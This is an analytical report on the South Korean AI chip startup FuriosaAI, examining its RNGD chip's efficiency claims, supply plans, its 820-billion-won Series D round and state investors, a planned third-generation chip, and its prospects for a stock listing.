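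The power figures are the weak point in FuriosaAI's claim of twice as many users. The company scaled the four-card results up to eight cards and divided them by nominal server power, 3.0 kilowatts for RNGD and 6.5 for the GPUs. With those ratings, any chip that matched the Nvidia card's output would score 6.5 ÷ 3.0 = 2.17 times as much per kilowatt. The claim is therefore mostly a restatement of the equal-throughput claim, with the servers' power ratings applied.

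The page's per-kilowatt figures also imply that an RNGD card produces less than an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. At 37 tokens a second per user, the page lists RNGD at 779 tokens a second per kilowatt, 1.66 times the Nvidia figure. An RNGD server would then produce about 2,340 tokens a second and the Nvidia server about 3,050, which puts RNGD at 77% of Nvidia's output per card. In the page's best case, an advantage of "up to 2×" per kilowatt, RNGD would reach about 92%.

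An earlier test shows how much the choice of latency target matters. In April 2026 FuriosaAI reported that a month of software work had raised the output of four RNGD cards from about 750 to 1,100 tokens a second with 32 users (47%), and from 1,200 to 1,500 with 64 (25%). But the number of users the cards could serve within the latency target rose 8.2-fold, from 5.8 to 47.5.

Both statements can be true because the second counts only users who get a minimum speed, apparently 30 tokens a second, so a moderate speedup raised the count sharply. With the old software, 32 users got about 23 tokens a second each, and RNGD could serve only a handful of users at the minimum speed. With the new software, the 32 users got 34 tokens a second each, and RNGD could accept more users until the speed fell to 30.

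The same effect can make a competitor look terrible. The April post exists in two versions with the same date. FuriosaAI's *RNGD serves up to 7.4× more SLO-compliant users than RTX Pro 6000* (2026) bases its headline figure on a target of 50 tokens a second, at which four RNGD cards served 3.4 times as many users as four Nvidia cards. Multiplying that by the difference in power gives a ratio of more than seven. At 40 tokens a second, RNGD's lead per card was only 20%. The other version omits the 50-token target and claims 1.8 to 2 times as many users for the same rack power. That summary is more sensible, but this version is inconsistent too, giving the advantage at 30 tokens a second as 1.9 times in one place and 2.5 in another.

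The figure of 2.5 depends partly on power left unused in the GPU rack, as in the rack comparison with LG's GPUs. At 15 kilowatts, five RNGD servers serve 474 users and two GPU servers serve 187. That is about 95 and 94 users per server, so the difference comes from the number of servers. A 20-kilowatt rack would hold six RNGD servers or three GPU servers, and the ratio would fall to 2. It would also fall to 2 in the 15-kilowatt rack if the operator removed one RNGD server to leave power for network switches, which FuriosaAI's calculation excludes.

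RNGD also started answering sooner in the April test, a result that doesn't depend on power ratings. At the 30-token target, it produced the first token after 1.1 to 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.7 to 4.4 seconds for the Nvidia cards. The chip reads the prompt during this time, a stage in which RNGD also made good use of its arithmetic units in the 2024 measurements. Users of a search page or chatbot would notice the difference.

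RNGD's efficiency advantage has not yet been independently confirmed. In the comparison with the most outside involvement, which FuriosaAI published with Lablup, RNGD produced 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens per watt as GPUs. That is well below 2, possibly because GPUs often draw less than their rated power in real use. FuriosaAI offers prospective customers a dedicated server on which they can measure speed and "power at the wall" with their own software. Buyers can therefore test this privately, and the purchases that follow will be better evidence than either company's charts.

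The RTX PRO 6000 is a defensible choice of rival. FuriosaAI says customers running models of this size see it as the best value among GPUs, and a small business is more likely to consider it than a rack of Nvidia's largest systems. But it has 96 GB of memory, twice as much as RNGD, which gives it more room for long conversations or larger models.

### What a card costs

FuriosaAI doesn't publish a price for the card or the server, and its product page directs buyers to the sales team. This is normal for data center hardware, but it makes the company's claims about cost impossible to check. FuriosaAI says Daum cut its total cost of ownership, the price of the hardware plus the cost of running it, by at least half compared with "traditional GPUs". The price of the cards would be a large part of that total.

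Lower electricity use alone can't produce such a saving. By FuriosaAI's figures, an RNGD server draws 3.5 kilowatts less than one with RTX PRO 6000 cards. At an assumed $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, running it all year would save about $3,100, or $380 per card. Over four years, the saving would be roughly $1,500 per card, excluding cooling. If the two cards did the same work, a buyer with power to spare shouldn't pay much more than that extra for each RNGD card.

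Efficiency matters more to a buyer who can't get more power. An operator with a full building can roughly double its capacity by choosing the more efficient server, and the extra income could be worth far more than the electricity. FuriosaAI's best customers are therefore companies with old, air-cooled data centers and a fixed grid connection, and it aims its marketing at them.

The rough estimate of parts costs for the January plan, $1,350 to $4,000 per card, suggests a minimum price. Sales of 20,000 cards would bring in $100 million at an assumed price of $5,000 each, or $200 million at $10,000. Early customers may well pay less than later ones, because a startup has good reason to offer discounts to companies it can name publicly.

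### Memory, wafers and "secured" capacity

To make 40,000 cards, FuriosaAI needs 80,000 stacks of HBM3, two per card, or 1.9 million gigabytes in total. It also needs 800 wafers, at the assumed yield of 50 working chips per wafer.

These orders are small for the suppliers. Nvidia's B200 carries eight stacks, so 80,000 stacks would supply only 10,000 of those GPUs. A supplier can therefore fit FuriosaAI in without much trouble, but it also loses little by delaying the company's orders when a larger customer wants more. Wafers may be easier to get, because RNGD uses a 5-nanometer process that is no longer used for the newest AI chips. Attaching the memory to the processor requires specialized packaging lines, which FuriosaAI shares with much bigger buyers.

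Memory supply is the greater worry. Dina contrasts FuriosaAI's production plan with Micron's warning of a shortage into 2028, and ServerNews reported a similar forecast from Samsung. RNGD also depends on an older generation of HBM, and manufacturers have a strong incentive to move their production lines to newer, more profitable generations.

FuriosaAI has planned versions of RNGD with the newer HBM3E memory. According to KoreaTechDesk's *FuriosaAI Expands RNGD Production and HBM3E-Based Lineup While Preparing Series D Funding*, one would raise the memory of a single-chip card to about 72 GB. Another, called Renegade+ Max, would put two chips and about 144 GB on one card and is due to enter production in the second half of 2026. The added capacity would help with long conversations, where RNGD runs out of memory first. But each Max card uses four stacks, so the same 80,000 stacks would make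 only 20,000 of them, and a production target counted in cards may not show that change.

FuriosaAI says it has "secured" the memory and factory capacity for more than 40,000 cards in 2027. That could mean that suppliers accepted a forecast and promised to do their best, that they reserved capacity in return for a deposit, or that FuriosaAI placed orders it can't cancel. The company hasn't said which, or whether the memory and the wafers are on the same terms.

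Peddie thinks a published production schedule gives software companies a supply they can plan around. That is true only if the supply commitments are firm; otherwise SK Hynix or TSMC could favor a larger customer, leaving FuriosaAI with fewer than 40,000 cards. But firm commitments would also require FuriosaAI to pay for the parts whether or not the cards sell. By the same rough estimate, parts for 40,000 cards would cost between $54 million and $160 million, for a chip that will be three years past its first samples by mid-2027. Stockholm is the only project with a published number of cards, and even if all of it went ahead in 2027, FuriosaAI would still need buyers for more than 31,000 others.

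## October 2026: the round closes at $620 million

FuriosaAI announced on October 28, 2026 (October 29 in Seoul) that it had completed its Series D at 820 billion won, or $620 million. In January it had wanted to raise $300 million to $500 million, but by the summer it was planning on about 800 billion won, which the final total exceeded by only 2.5%. *퓨리오사AI, 8200억 시리즈D 투자유치…기업가치 3.8조* (전, 2026) describes the total as well above the original target, which is true of the lower end of January's range.

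The increase also looks larger in dollars because the won strengthened. In January, $500 million was worth about 740 billion won. At that rate, 820 billion won would have been $554 million, so more than half of the $120 million above January's upper limit came from the exchange rate. FuriosaAI still benefits from the extra dollars, since foundries and memory makers generally charge in dollars.

### Five months from approval to payment

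By April 21, FuriosaAI had found about 400 billion won of demand among private South Korean investors, according to Asia Business Daily's *300 Billion to Be Injected*. FuriosaAI needed this demand because the state's National Growth Fund invests only in companies that have already secured enough private capital. People in the finance industry expected the fund and the state-owned Korea Development Bank (KDB) to add around 300 billion won.

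On May 28 the fund's investment committee approved more than that, under a plan that combined 370 billion won from the fund, 30 billion from KDB and 400 billion from private investors, according to Digital Today's *National Growth Fund bets 800 billion won on FuriosaAI*. In that headline and others about a state investment, the 800 billion won figure includes the private half.

In late July, 박 of Electronic Times still expected investors to finish paying in early August. FuriosaAI amended its statutory notice for the main block of shares five times between July 15 and October 1. The final version lists nine payment dates, four between July 27 and September 4 and five in the second half of October. The last date, October 30, came after the company had announced that the round was complete.

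The notices give no reason for the delay. Price doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, because a smaller notice, last amended on July 14, has the same price per share as the October version of the main notice.

A change in the mix of investors is a more likely cause. State institutions paid about 420 billion won, which left 400 billion for everyone else, as planned in May. But foreign investors supplied about 145 billion of that, so private South Korean investors supplied only about 255 billion, compared with the 400 billion reported in April. Either some of them dropped out over the summer, or FuriosaAI gave them fewer shares to make room for foreign investors it wanted. Either way, the company would have had to negotiate with new investors after the state's approval, which is consistent with the late payment dates.

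### Who paid

The table lists the investors in the round. Most amounts come from the copy of FuriosaAI's announcement on Design & Reuse. The last column is each amount divided by the $2.9 billion post-money valuation, and it covers only shares bought in this round.

| Investor | Amount (millions of dollars) | Share of the round | Stake bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | 280 | 45% | 9.7% |
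| Existing shareholders, including $22 million from KDB | 125 | 20% | 4.3% |
| International investors | 110 | 18% | 3.8% |
| United Asset Management Company (UAMCO) | 30 | 5% | 1.0% |
| Export-Import Bank of Korea | about 15 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Hanwha Asset Management and unnamed investors | about 60 | 10% | 2.1% |
| Total | 620 | 100% | 21.4% |

The Export-Import Bank invested 20 billion won, its first direct investment in a startup, according to 문 (2026), in *수은, 퓨리오사AI에 200억 직접투자...첫 벤처기업 지분투자*. Until a change in the law took effect on June 24, the bank could buy shares only in companies to which it had also given a loan or guarantee. The table converts the investment at the round's exchange rate. TXF's *Kexim invests KRW20bn in FuriosaAI* (2026) put it at $12.88 million in June, when the won was weaker.

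Peddie pointed out that the announcement's three main groups of investors add up to only $515 million. UAMCO and the Export-Import Bank account for about $45 million of the remaining $105 million. UAMCO was the largest new domestic investor after the state fund, so Hanwha must have invested less than $30 million, and investors not named in the announcement must have invested at least $30 million. These may include Korea Investment Partners and Woori Financial Group, which Digital Today listed among the expected investors in May.

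The National Growth Fund, KDB and the Export-Import Bank together supplied 51% of the money. In the 2025 bridge round, the two state banking groups supplied 30%.

The largest foreign investor was Infinitum, an American firm that 전 credits with leading a major investment in Groq. Other foreign investors included Cisco Investments, NeoFort Holding of Abu Dhabi and QUDA Capital Partners of Singapore. QUDA's founder, Charlie Foo, is a former Nvidia executive who also advises FuriosaAI, so its investment is not a fully independent endorsement.

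FuriosaAI had said in January that it was talking to strategic investors in the US, Asia and the Middle East. It raised money from all three regions, but together they provided less than a fifth of the total, and none of these investors has announced an order for RNGD. The two best-known users of the chip, LG and Samsung SDS, aren't among the named investors. Naver, an internet company and one of FuriosaAI's seed investors, bought more shares through its Silicon Valley arm and could plausibly use the chips itself.

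### Three times the value, not four

Before the new cash, FuriosaAI was worth $2.28 billion ($2.9 billion minus $620 million). The new shares make up about 21% of the company, so a shareholder who owned 10% before the round and bought none of them now owns 7.9%.

Bloomberg reported that FuriosaAI's valuation had quadrupled from $735 million, according to Dina. The new post-money valuation of $2.9 billion is 3.9 times the previous one, but it includes the $620 million in cash that investors had just paid in. The shares that already existed after the bridge round rose in value from $735 million to $2.28 billion, or 3.1 times. A 1% stake after the bridge round was worth $7.35 million and is now a 0.79% stake worth about $22.8 million.

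In won, the valuation nearly tripled, from 1 trillion to 2.98 trillion. By October, this was expected. Industry officials had mentioned a figure of about 3 trillion won in January, and Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026) reported that Tae Yoon-seon, an analyst at KB Securities, had estimated in June that the company was worth about that much before the investment.

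The shareholders who rejected Meta's offer in March 2025 have also done well on paper. They kept about 83% of the company after the bridge round, going by WowTale's figures. At the Series D price, that stake was worth about 2.5 trillion won, roughly twice the 1.2 trillion won that Meta reportedly offered for the whole company. But nobody has offered to buy all of these shares at the new price.

### What kind of shares they bought

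Investors paid 1,699,449 won each for FuriosaAI's Class 6 redeemable convertible preferred shares. A holder can convert each share into an ordinary share or, within a set period, ask the company to return the money. FuriosaAI's two notices cover up to 424,817 shares, worth 722 billion won. The other 98 billion won or so of the round must have come in under other notices or in another form.

The choice between converting and redeeming protects the investor if the price falls. The National Growth Fund paid 370 billion won for 9.7% of FuriosaAI. If the company's value doubles to 7.6 trillion won and the fund's stake stays at 9.7%, it can convert to ordinary shares worth about 740 billion. If the value halves to 1.9 trillion, the ordinary shares would be worth only 185 billion, and the fund would do better to redeem and get its 370 billion back.

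An investor that wants to redeem its shares might not be able to, because South Korean company law lets a company redeem shares only out of its profits, and FuriosaAI makes losses. The right to redeem is therefore weakest when the investor is most likely to want to use it. It would be more useful if FuriosaAI became profitable but grew too slowly to justify its valuation.

The notices include no redemption date or interest rate, and no guarantee that investors will get their money back or that the company will list by a certain time. Investors often negotiate such terms in private contracts, so FuriosaAI may have agreed to some of them.

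The $2.9 billion valuation is also somewhat too high, because it prices the founders' and employees' ordinary shares as if they carried the same rights.

### The National Growth Fund

The South Korean government planned the fund in September 2025 to provide more than 150 trillion won over five years to industries such as AI, biotechnology and robotics, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025). That sum is about $113 billion at the exchange rate of FuriosaAI's round. The commission, the country's financial regulator, launched the fund that December.

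The fund lends much of its money. At the meeting that approved the FuriosaAI investment, the committee also approved a loan of 300 billion won for vaccine development at SK Bioscience and 500 billion won in equity and loans for two data centers of the games company Smilegate. FuriosaAI was the third company in which the fund took a direct stake, after its rival Rebellions and the model developer Upstage, which uses RNGD for search summaries.

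All three companies make AI models or chips rather than consumer services. People in the industry see this as a decision to build up the country's AI infrastructure and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to 유 (2026) in *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅*. The fund's stake in Upstage also matters when assessing FuriosaAI's customer list, because an order from Upstage would be a deal between two companies with the same state shareholder.

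A financial-sector source told Asia Business Daily that Rebellions had received the fund's first investment largely because it closed its funding round earlier, and not because its chips were better. If that is right, the state's approval of FuriosaAI shows that the company could attract private investors and worked in a favored industry, but it isn't evidence that government engineers had found RNGD superior.

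The committee's stated reason was that FuriosaAI didn't yet have large-scale sales and might run short of money as it moved into mass production. An official at the commission also praised the company's "independent competitiveness in the field of design," according to Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*.

### For and against the state's stake

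Lee Eog-weon, chair of the Financial Services Commission, has made the main argument for state money. He told a conference in March that AI needs large investments early, then patient capital, which can wait years for a return, while companies improve their hardware and find markets (Financial Services Commission's *FSC and MSIT hold joint conference on promoting AI semiconductor industry* (2026)). On May 12, about two weeks before the approval, he visited FuriosaAI and called on the financial industry to supply such capital for the sake of "AI sovereignty," according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Okwon Visits FuriosaAI* (2026).

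The argument fits FuriosaAI's history. RNGD took about four years to develop and bring to mass production, and venture funds may not want to wait that long again for a third chip.

Sovereignty is a weaker argument here. The state now co-owns a chip designer, but TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so a crisis there would cut off FuriosaAI's supply along with Nvidia's. The fund is also spending far more to buy other companies' chips than to develop South Korean ones. On November 26 it approved 216 billion won in equity and 1 trillion won in loans for a Hyundai Motor Group company that will buy about 20,000 GPUs, according to *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026). That is more than three times what the fund invested in FuriosaAI. Hyundai wants the GPUs to develop self-driving cars and robots, though, which probably involves a lot of training, and RNGD can't do that.

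Supporters also expect state money to attract private money. Rebellions says its state investment has a "K-certification" effect that makes foreign investors more willing to trust the company, according to Asia Business Daily's *Growth Momentum Fueled by the National Growth Fund*. FuriosaAI said in its October announcement that the fund had helped speed up the round.

The timing partly supports this. FuriosaAI named its foreign investors only after the state had approved its own investment, and they may well have found the approval reassuring. But the South Korean investors had reportedly offered 400 billion won by April, before the approval, and private investors as a whole ended up paying about the same amount. The state may have attracted some of that early money too, since its investment in Rebellions had already shown it was willing to match private investors. It's hard to tell how much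 FuriosaAI would have raised without the state's money.

The first objection is to the price, which is high for a company with so little revenue, as 박's comparison of the South Korean chip startups showed. Tae thinks the state's support will help FuriosaAI, but also notes its modest revenue and continuing losses. Neither argues that the state should have stayed out, but a public investor paying such a price takes a considerable risk with taxpayers' money.

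There are also reasons to think the state did not negotiate hard. President Lee Jae-myung visited FuriosaAI during his election campaign in April 2025 and said the company offered the public hope in AI. It would have been awkward for a state fund to walk away over the price a year later. KDB also had a conflict of interest, because it runs the part of the fund that made the investment and already owned FuriosaAI shares, which rose in value with the new price. The fund had a target of 30 trillion won in approvals for 2026, which rewards officials for spending money rather than getting a good deal.

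However, private investors paid about 400 billion won in the same round, and the foreign firms among them had no duty to support South Korean industry. The published notices show one class of share at one price, with no sign that the state paid more than private investors or agreed to absorb extra losses for them. This is fairly good evidence that the price wasn't purely political, but it isn't conclusive. Private investors can accept a higher price when they know that the state will supply half the money and probably won't want the company to fail.

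The other objection is that the public is heavily exposed to one company, though the fund's own exposure is small. Its approvals had passed 32 trillion won by early December, according to *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화* (박, 2026). FuriosaAI accounts for just over 1% of that. But the fund also invested 250 billion won in Rebellions, and KDB agreed to invest in both companies. If customers stay with Nvidia, both stakes will lose value. A bigger risk may be that FuriosaAI needs more money for its third chip, and the state then has to choose between investing again and letting its first stake lose most of its value.

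### A third chip for much larger data centers

FuriosaAI plans to spend the money on producing RNGD, improving its software and developing a third-generation chip (Gen 3). By the earlier rough estimate, parts for the RNGD cards planned for 2027 would take at most about a quarter of the round. Gen 3 is likely to take much of the rest. 이 reported in July that FuriosaAI was drawing up a research and development plan worth trillions of won, including the state fund's money, and that a large part would go to Gen 3.

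Gen 3's Korean code name, 스토크, appears in English as both "Stoke" and "Stork". FuriosaAI is designing the chip for a 2-nanometer process, several generations ahead of RNGD's 5-nanometer one, and for HBM4 or HBM4E memory. An image FuriosaAI released appears to show two large compute chiplets, two input/output chips and space for twelve HBM stacks, according to Digital Citizen's *FuriosaAI and Broadcom are building a 2nm AI inference chip*. Chiplets are smaller chips that work together in one package. Designers use them because a foundry can't print a single chip above a certain size.

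In September, FuriosaAI's hardware chief, Youngjin Cho, presented the twelve-stack design at an event for chip designers, according to *퓨리오사AI, 3세대 칩에 HBM 12개 탑재...HBM 물량 조달 어떻게?* (전, 2026). The comparison with RNGD below assumes that each stack holds 36 GB and transfers 2 TB a second, the rate the HBM4 standard allows.

| | RNGD | Gen 3, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 5 nm | 2 nm |
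| HBM stacks | 2 | 12 |
| Memory | 48 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | 24 TB/s |
| Speed limit for one user, 32-billion-parameter model at 8 bits | 47 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s |

That would be a large improvement on RNGD, but not on what competitors are building. AMD's MI455X, announced for 2026, also has 432 GB of HBM4. FuriosaAI would still have to win on efficiency, price or availability.

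**Broadcom's links.** The largest models don't fit on one chip, even with this much memory, so several chips have to share the work. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and conversations need additional memory. If the chips split each layer, each calculates part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before the next layer can start. This happens many times for every token, so slow connections leave the chips idle.

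RNGD cards exchange data through PCIe, the standard slots in a server, at up to about 64 GB a second in each direction. Nvidia's NVLink moves 900 GB a second each way on its Blackwell GPUs and lets 72 of them work almost like one large chip. FuriosaAI wants to catch up with the help of Broadcom, an American company that makes networking chips and helps Google build its TPUs. According to 이, Gen 3 will connect chips using Broadcom's links, which are based on high-speed Ethernet. Ethernet is an open standard, so customers wouldn't have to buy all their networking equipment from one supplier, as they largely do with NVLink.

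The partnership should also make the design less risky, because Broadcom has experience with fast links and multiple chiplets, and FuriosaAI has never built a chip with either. Financial News puts the cost of the planned work with Broadcom on mass production at more than 200 billion won (about $150 million), nearly a quarter of the round.

Spending even one trillion won on research and development would take more than the whole Series D. Unless RNGD sells very well, FuriosaAI will probably have to raise more money before Gen 3 brings in revenue.

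Neither Tae's June analysis nor 전's report on the funding gives a date for the Gen 3 chip. RNGD took four years to reach mass production, so if FuriosaAI started serious work on Gen 3 in mid-2025, when it raised money for its next chip, a rough guess for mass production is 2029. It could come sooner with Broadcom's help, or later because the design is more complicated.

FuriosaAI will also need much more from memory makers for its Gen 3 chips, which use twelve stacks each. Making 10,000 of these chips would take 120,000 stacks, 1.5 times as many as all the RNGD cards planned for 2027 will need. At the $20 per GB assumed earlier for RNGD's memory, the stacks would cost $86 million, and HBM4 is likely to be more expensive. FuriosaAI would have to compete with Nvidia and AMD for them.

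FuriosaAI is aiming Gen 3 at hyperscalers, the companies that run the world's largest data centers. A single order from one of them could be larger than everything FuriosaAI has sold so far. But Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own AI chips, and they buy enough GPUs to negotiate hard with Nvidia. They would expect FuriosaAI to deliver tens of thousands of chips on time, in complete racks, with software that works on their newest models from the first day. FuriosaAI hasn't yet shown it can do this with RNGD, whose largest announced project is for 8,800 cards.

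Gen 3 would probably also lack the low power draw and air cooling that make RNGD attractive to its present customers. FuriosaAI hasn't published a power rating for Gen 3, but Nvidia's B200, with eight stacks of memory, draws up to 1,000 watts. Gen 3, with twelve stacks and two large compute chiplets, may well need liquid cooling. If the hyperscalers don't buy it, FuriosaAI may be unable to sell it to the banks, public agencies and smaller cloud companies it is now courting with RNGD.

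## The stock listing: from 2027 to late 2028

A listing is the most obvious way for FuriosaAI to raise the extra money that Gen 3 will probably need, but the date under consideration has slipped. In January 2026, the company was considering a listing "as early as 2027," according to Verdict's summary of Bloomberg's report. On July 28, 박 reported that FuriosaAI was looking at the second half of 2028.

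FuriosaAI hasn't publicly committed to either date. Bloomberg's unnamed sources gave only the earliest possible year, and 박 attributes the later date to people in the industry. The delay could therefore be anywhere from about half a year, if the company had been thinking of December 2027, to nearly two years. 전's October article on the completed round mentions no listing date.

It also does not name an exchange. Nasdaq was still a possibility in January, according to KoreaTechDesk. A first listing in Seoul now looks more likely, because a state fund for building up South Korean industry owns nearly a tenth of the company and might find a New York listing awkward to explain. FuriosaAI could still sell shares to Americans later, as its rival Rebellions hopes to do.

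### Revenue and losses

FuriosaAI's revenue rose to 5.7 billion won in 2025, equivalent to about 400 RNGD cards at $10,000 each. That figure is almost useless as a guide to demand for RNGD because mass production began only in January 2026. The 2026 accounts, which the company should publish in the spring of 2027, will be the first that can show whether customers want the chip in quantity.

The net loss in those accounts may be very large, and part of it may come from the kind of shares FuriosaAI sells rather than from spending. Listed South Korean companies must follow international accounting standards, which treat a share that its holder can hand back for cash as partly a debt. The holder's right to convert it into ordinary shares may also count as a liability if the number of ordinary shares the holder would receive can change. The company must then revalue that right regularly. The right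 becomes more valuable as the company does, and the company records the increase as a loss.

In the 2025 bridge round, for example, investors paid 170 billion won for 17% of the company. At the Series D pre-money valuation, that stake was worth about 507 billion won. If all of those shares were convertible preferred shares and FuriosaAI accounts for them this way, it would record a loss of roughly 337 billion won, 59 times its 2025 revenue, without spending anything. Shares from earlier rounds could add to the loss. The same effect may explain part of the $109 million loss in 2024.

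The loss stops when the investors convert their shares and the liability becomes ordinary equity. South Korean startups usually ask investors to do this before a listing to make the balance sheet look healthier. The Financial Supervisory Service, which examines company accounts and offering documents, is watching how companies treat such shares. Agreements with investors, including their rights to early redemption, have become more complicated and are one of four subjects for the regulator's review of 2025 accounts, according to Samil PwC's *기업회계기준 브리핑* (2025).

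The operating loss, which leaves out these revaluations, is a better measure of how fast FuriosaAI spends money, and its cash balance determines how long it can wait to list. Spread over the 26 months from the end of October 2026 to the end of 2028, the Series D's $620 million is roughly $24 million a month, before any income from sales. In its first eight years, the company raised an average of $2.6 million a month. FuriosaAI can therefore probably pay its staff and buy parts for RNGD until late 2028 without listing, but it may not be able to fund a Gen 3 research program costing a trillion won or more.

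### A valuation of 670 times revenue

The Series D valued FuriosaAI at 3.8 trillion won, or 667 times its 2025 revenue. Excluding the 820 billion won of new cash, it was valued at 523 times that revenue.

The table compares this with Rebellions and DeepX, a South Korean designer of low-power AI chips for devices such as robots and cameras. DeepX was still raising its Series D of 300 billion to 350 billion won when Electronic Times published DeepX's valuation in July.

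| | 2025 revenue (billion won) | Valuation (trillion won) | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI | 5.7 | 3.8 | 667 |
| Rebellions | 32 | 3.4 | 106 |
| DeepX | 3.3 | 2.85 | 864 |

The figure for Rebellions comes from an Electronic Times editorial, *AI반도체 3총사, 늦더라도 크게 가야* (2026), which valued FuriosaAI at about 3 trillion won. 박's article, published in the same newspaper that day, roughly reverses the two valuations, with 3.4 trillion for FuriosaAI and about 3 trillion for Rebellions. The editorial is probably right. Rebellions' March round valued it at $2.34 billion, more than 3.5 trillion won at that round's exchange rate, and FuriosaAI's valuation before its new cash turned out to be 3 trillion. If 박's figure for Rebellions were correct, Rebellions' multiple would be 94 instead of 106, which hardly changes the comparison.

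Multiples this high are a poor guide to whether a price is reasonable, because the revenue they are based on is so small. FuriosaAI would need revenue of only 36 billion won, or $27 million, to bring its multiple down to that of Rebellions. It could earn that by selling 2,700 cards at $10,000 each, or 5,400 at $5,000. By then Rebellions will have reported higher sales too, so FuriosaAI would only be matching its rival's earlier multiple. Even so, one ordinary year of sales could lower FuriosaAI's multiple substantially.

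### What card sales would be worth

FuriosaAI doesn't publish a price for RNGD, so any sales forecast needs an assumed one.

RNGD's price can be estimated from that of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, the card FuriosaAI compares it with, which sold for about $8,500 in 2025. At that price, RNGD would match the Nvidia card's output per dollar if it cost $6,500 to $7,800, since FuriosaAI's own figures show it producing 77% to 92% as much. Four years of lower electricity bills might add $1,500 to what buyers would pay. But they will want a discount because RNGD has half the memory and unfamiliar software, and early customers may want a larger one. A price between $5,000 and $10,000 seems plausible.

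The next table divides the $2.9 billion valuation by a year's revenue at each end of that range.

| Cards sold in a year | Equivalent to | Revenue at $5,000 (millions) | Multiple | Revenue at $10,000 (millions) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | A tenth of 2026 production | $10 | 290 | $20 | 145 |
| 8,800 | The whole Stockholm project | $44 | 66 | $88 | 33 |
| 20,000 | All of 2026 production | $100 | 29 | $200 | 15 |
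| 40,000 | Planned production for 2027 | $200 | 15 | $400 | 7 |

The number of cards sold matters most, because the price probably lies within a factor of two, whereas sales could range from a couple of thousand cards to the entire production. The orders FuriosaAI has made public total far fewer than 20,000 cards. Cards the company keeps and rents out, as it probably does for Daum's search summaries, would also bring in money more slowly. A $10,000 card that earns back its price over four years adds only $2,500 to the first year's revenue.

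The price affects profit more than the table shows. The parts for a card were roughly estimated earlier to cost between $1,350 and $4,000. If they cost $4,000, FuriosaAI keeps $1,000 from a card sold at $5,000 and $6,000 from one sold at $10,000. Doubling the price would then increase the gross profit on 40,000 cards sixfold, from $40 million to $240 million. The company would still have to pay its engineers and develop Gen 3 out of that.

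The Series D investors also want a profit. To double their money by late 2028, they need FuriosaAI to be worth about $5.8 billion, ignoring any new shares. If public investors pay ten times sales, which would be generous for a hardware company without a long record, FuriosaAI would need annual revenue of $580 million. At $7,500 a card, that is about 77,000 cards, nearly twice the production planned for 2027.

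### Listing without a profit

Losses alone wouldn't bar FuriosaAI from listing in South Korea. Since 2021, companies with an expected market value of at least 1 trillion won have been able to list on Kospi even if they don't meet its revenue and profit requirements. FuriosaAI would still qualify if its current valuation fell by nearly three-quarters. Kosdaq has a separate track for technology companies, which need a good grade from approved evaluators instead of a record of profit. Biotech firms with no products on sale have often used it.

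Whichever market it chooses, the company first applies to the Korea Exchange for a preliminary review of its business, finances and management. The review took almost three months for SFC, a maker of materials for OLED screens that applied to join Kospi on July 24, 2026, according to 심 (2026), in *코스피 IPO 공모액 작년 4분의 1 밑돌아…SFC 몸값 시험대[IPO 엑스레이]*. The company then files an offering document with the Financial Supervisory Service, and its banks ask large investors how many shares they would buy and at what price.

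The banks have to suggest a price range before they can ask. For a profitable company, they typically multiply its earnings by the price-earnings ratio of similar listed companies. For a company without earnings, they have to use a forecast. Suppose FuriosaAI told investors in 2028 that it would earn a net profit of 300 billion won in 2030. The banks might discount that by 20% a year for two years, to 208 billion won, then multiply by 25 to get 5.2 trillion. After a further 25% discount to attract buyers, the company would list at 3.9 trillion won, slightly above the Series D valuation.

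If investors believe only half of the forecast profit, the company is worth half as much. 300 billion won is about $227 million, almost as much as the gross profit on 40,000 cards in the favorable case above. To justify its current valuation by this method, FuriosaAI would have to persuade investors that it will sell far more RNGD cards than it now plans to make, or that Gen 3 will succeed.

South Korean investors have a recent reason to distrust such forecasts. Fadu, a fabless company that designs controllers for data center storage drives, listed on Kosdaq in August 2023 at a value of about 1.5 trillion won. It had forecast revenue of about 120 billion won for the year and had reported nearly 18 billion won for the first quarter. In November, investors learned that revenue had been 59 million won in the second quarter and 321 million won in the third. The next day, the shares fell 30%,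 the daily limit.

The second quarter had ended more than a month before the listing, but the buyers had seen results only up to March. Fadu blamed customers that had stopped ordering during a downturn in the storage market. A company with a few large customers can lose almost all of its revenue this way even if its product works, and FuriosaAI will probably have only a few large customers for some years.

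Afterward, the Financial Supervisory Service told companies to include in their offering documents provisional sales and profits up to the month before filing. This makes it much harder to list based on a forecast while sales are collapsing. If FuriosaAI made 40,000 cards in 2027 and sold 15,000, the rest would appear in its accounts as inventory, and investors would see that before buying shares.

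The rule also helps explain the choice of late 2028. A company that lists in the first half of 2027 has to rely mainly on its 2026 accounts. FuriosaAI's cards first arrived in quantity that year, and Samsung SDS began renting them out only in July. In the second half of 2028, investors could study sales for all of 2027, at the higher production rate, and for several months of 2028.

### Rebellions goes first

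Rebellions has also postponed its listing, though by less. 박 reports earlier talk of a 2026 listing. Chief executive Park Sung-hyun told Reuters in July that the South Korean market was the priority and he was watching volatility, according to *리벨리온, 내년 상반기 코스피 상장 추진⋯美 ADR도 검토* (황, 2026). Rebellions plans to finish its paperwork by the end of 2026 and list on Kospi in the first or second quarter of 2027, with JPMorgan and Samsung Securities as its banks. If its review takes as long as SFC's, the second quarter is more likely.

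FuriosaAI may later offer American depositary receipts, certificates that trade on a US exchange and represent shares held in South Korea. Park cited the memory maker SK Hynix, a FuriosaAI shareholder, as a model. The receipts would give FuriosaAI access to American technology investors without making it choose between listing in Seoul and New York.

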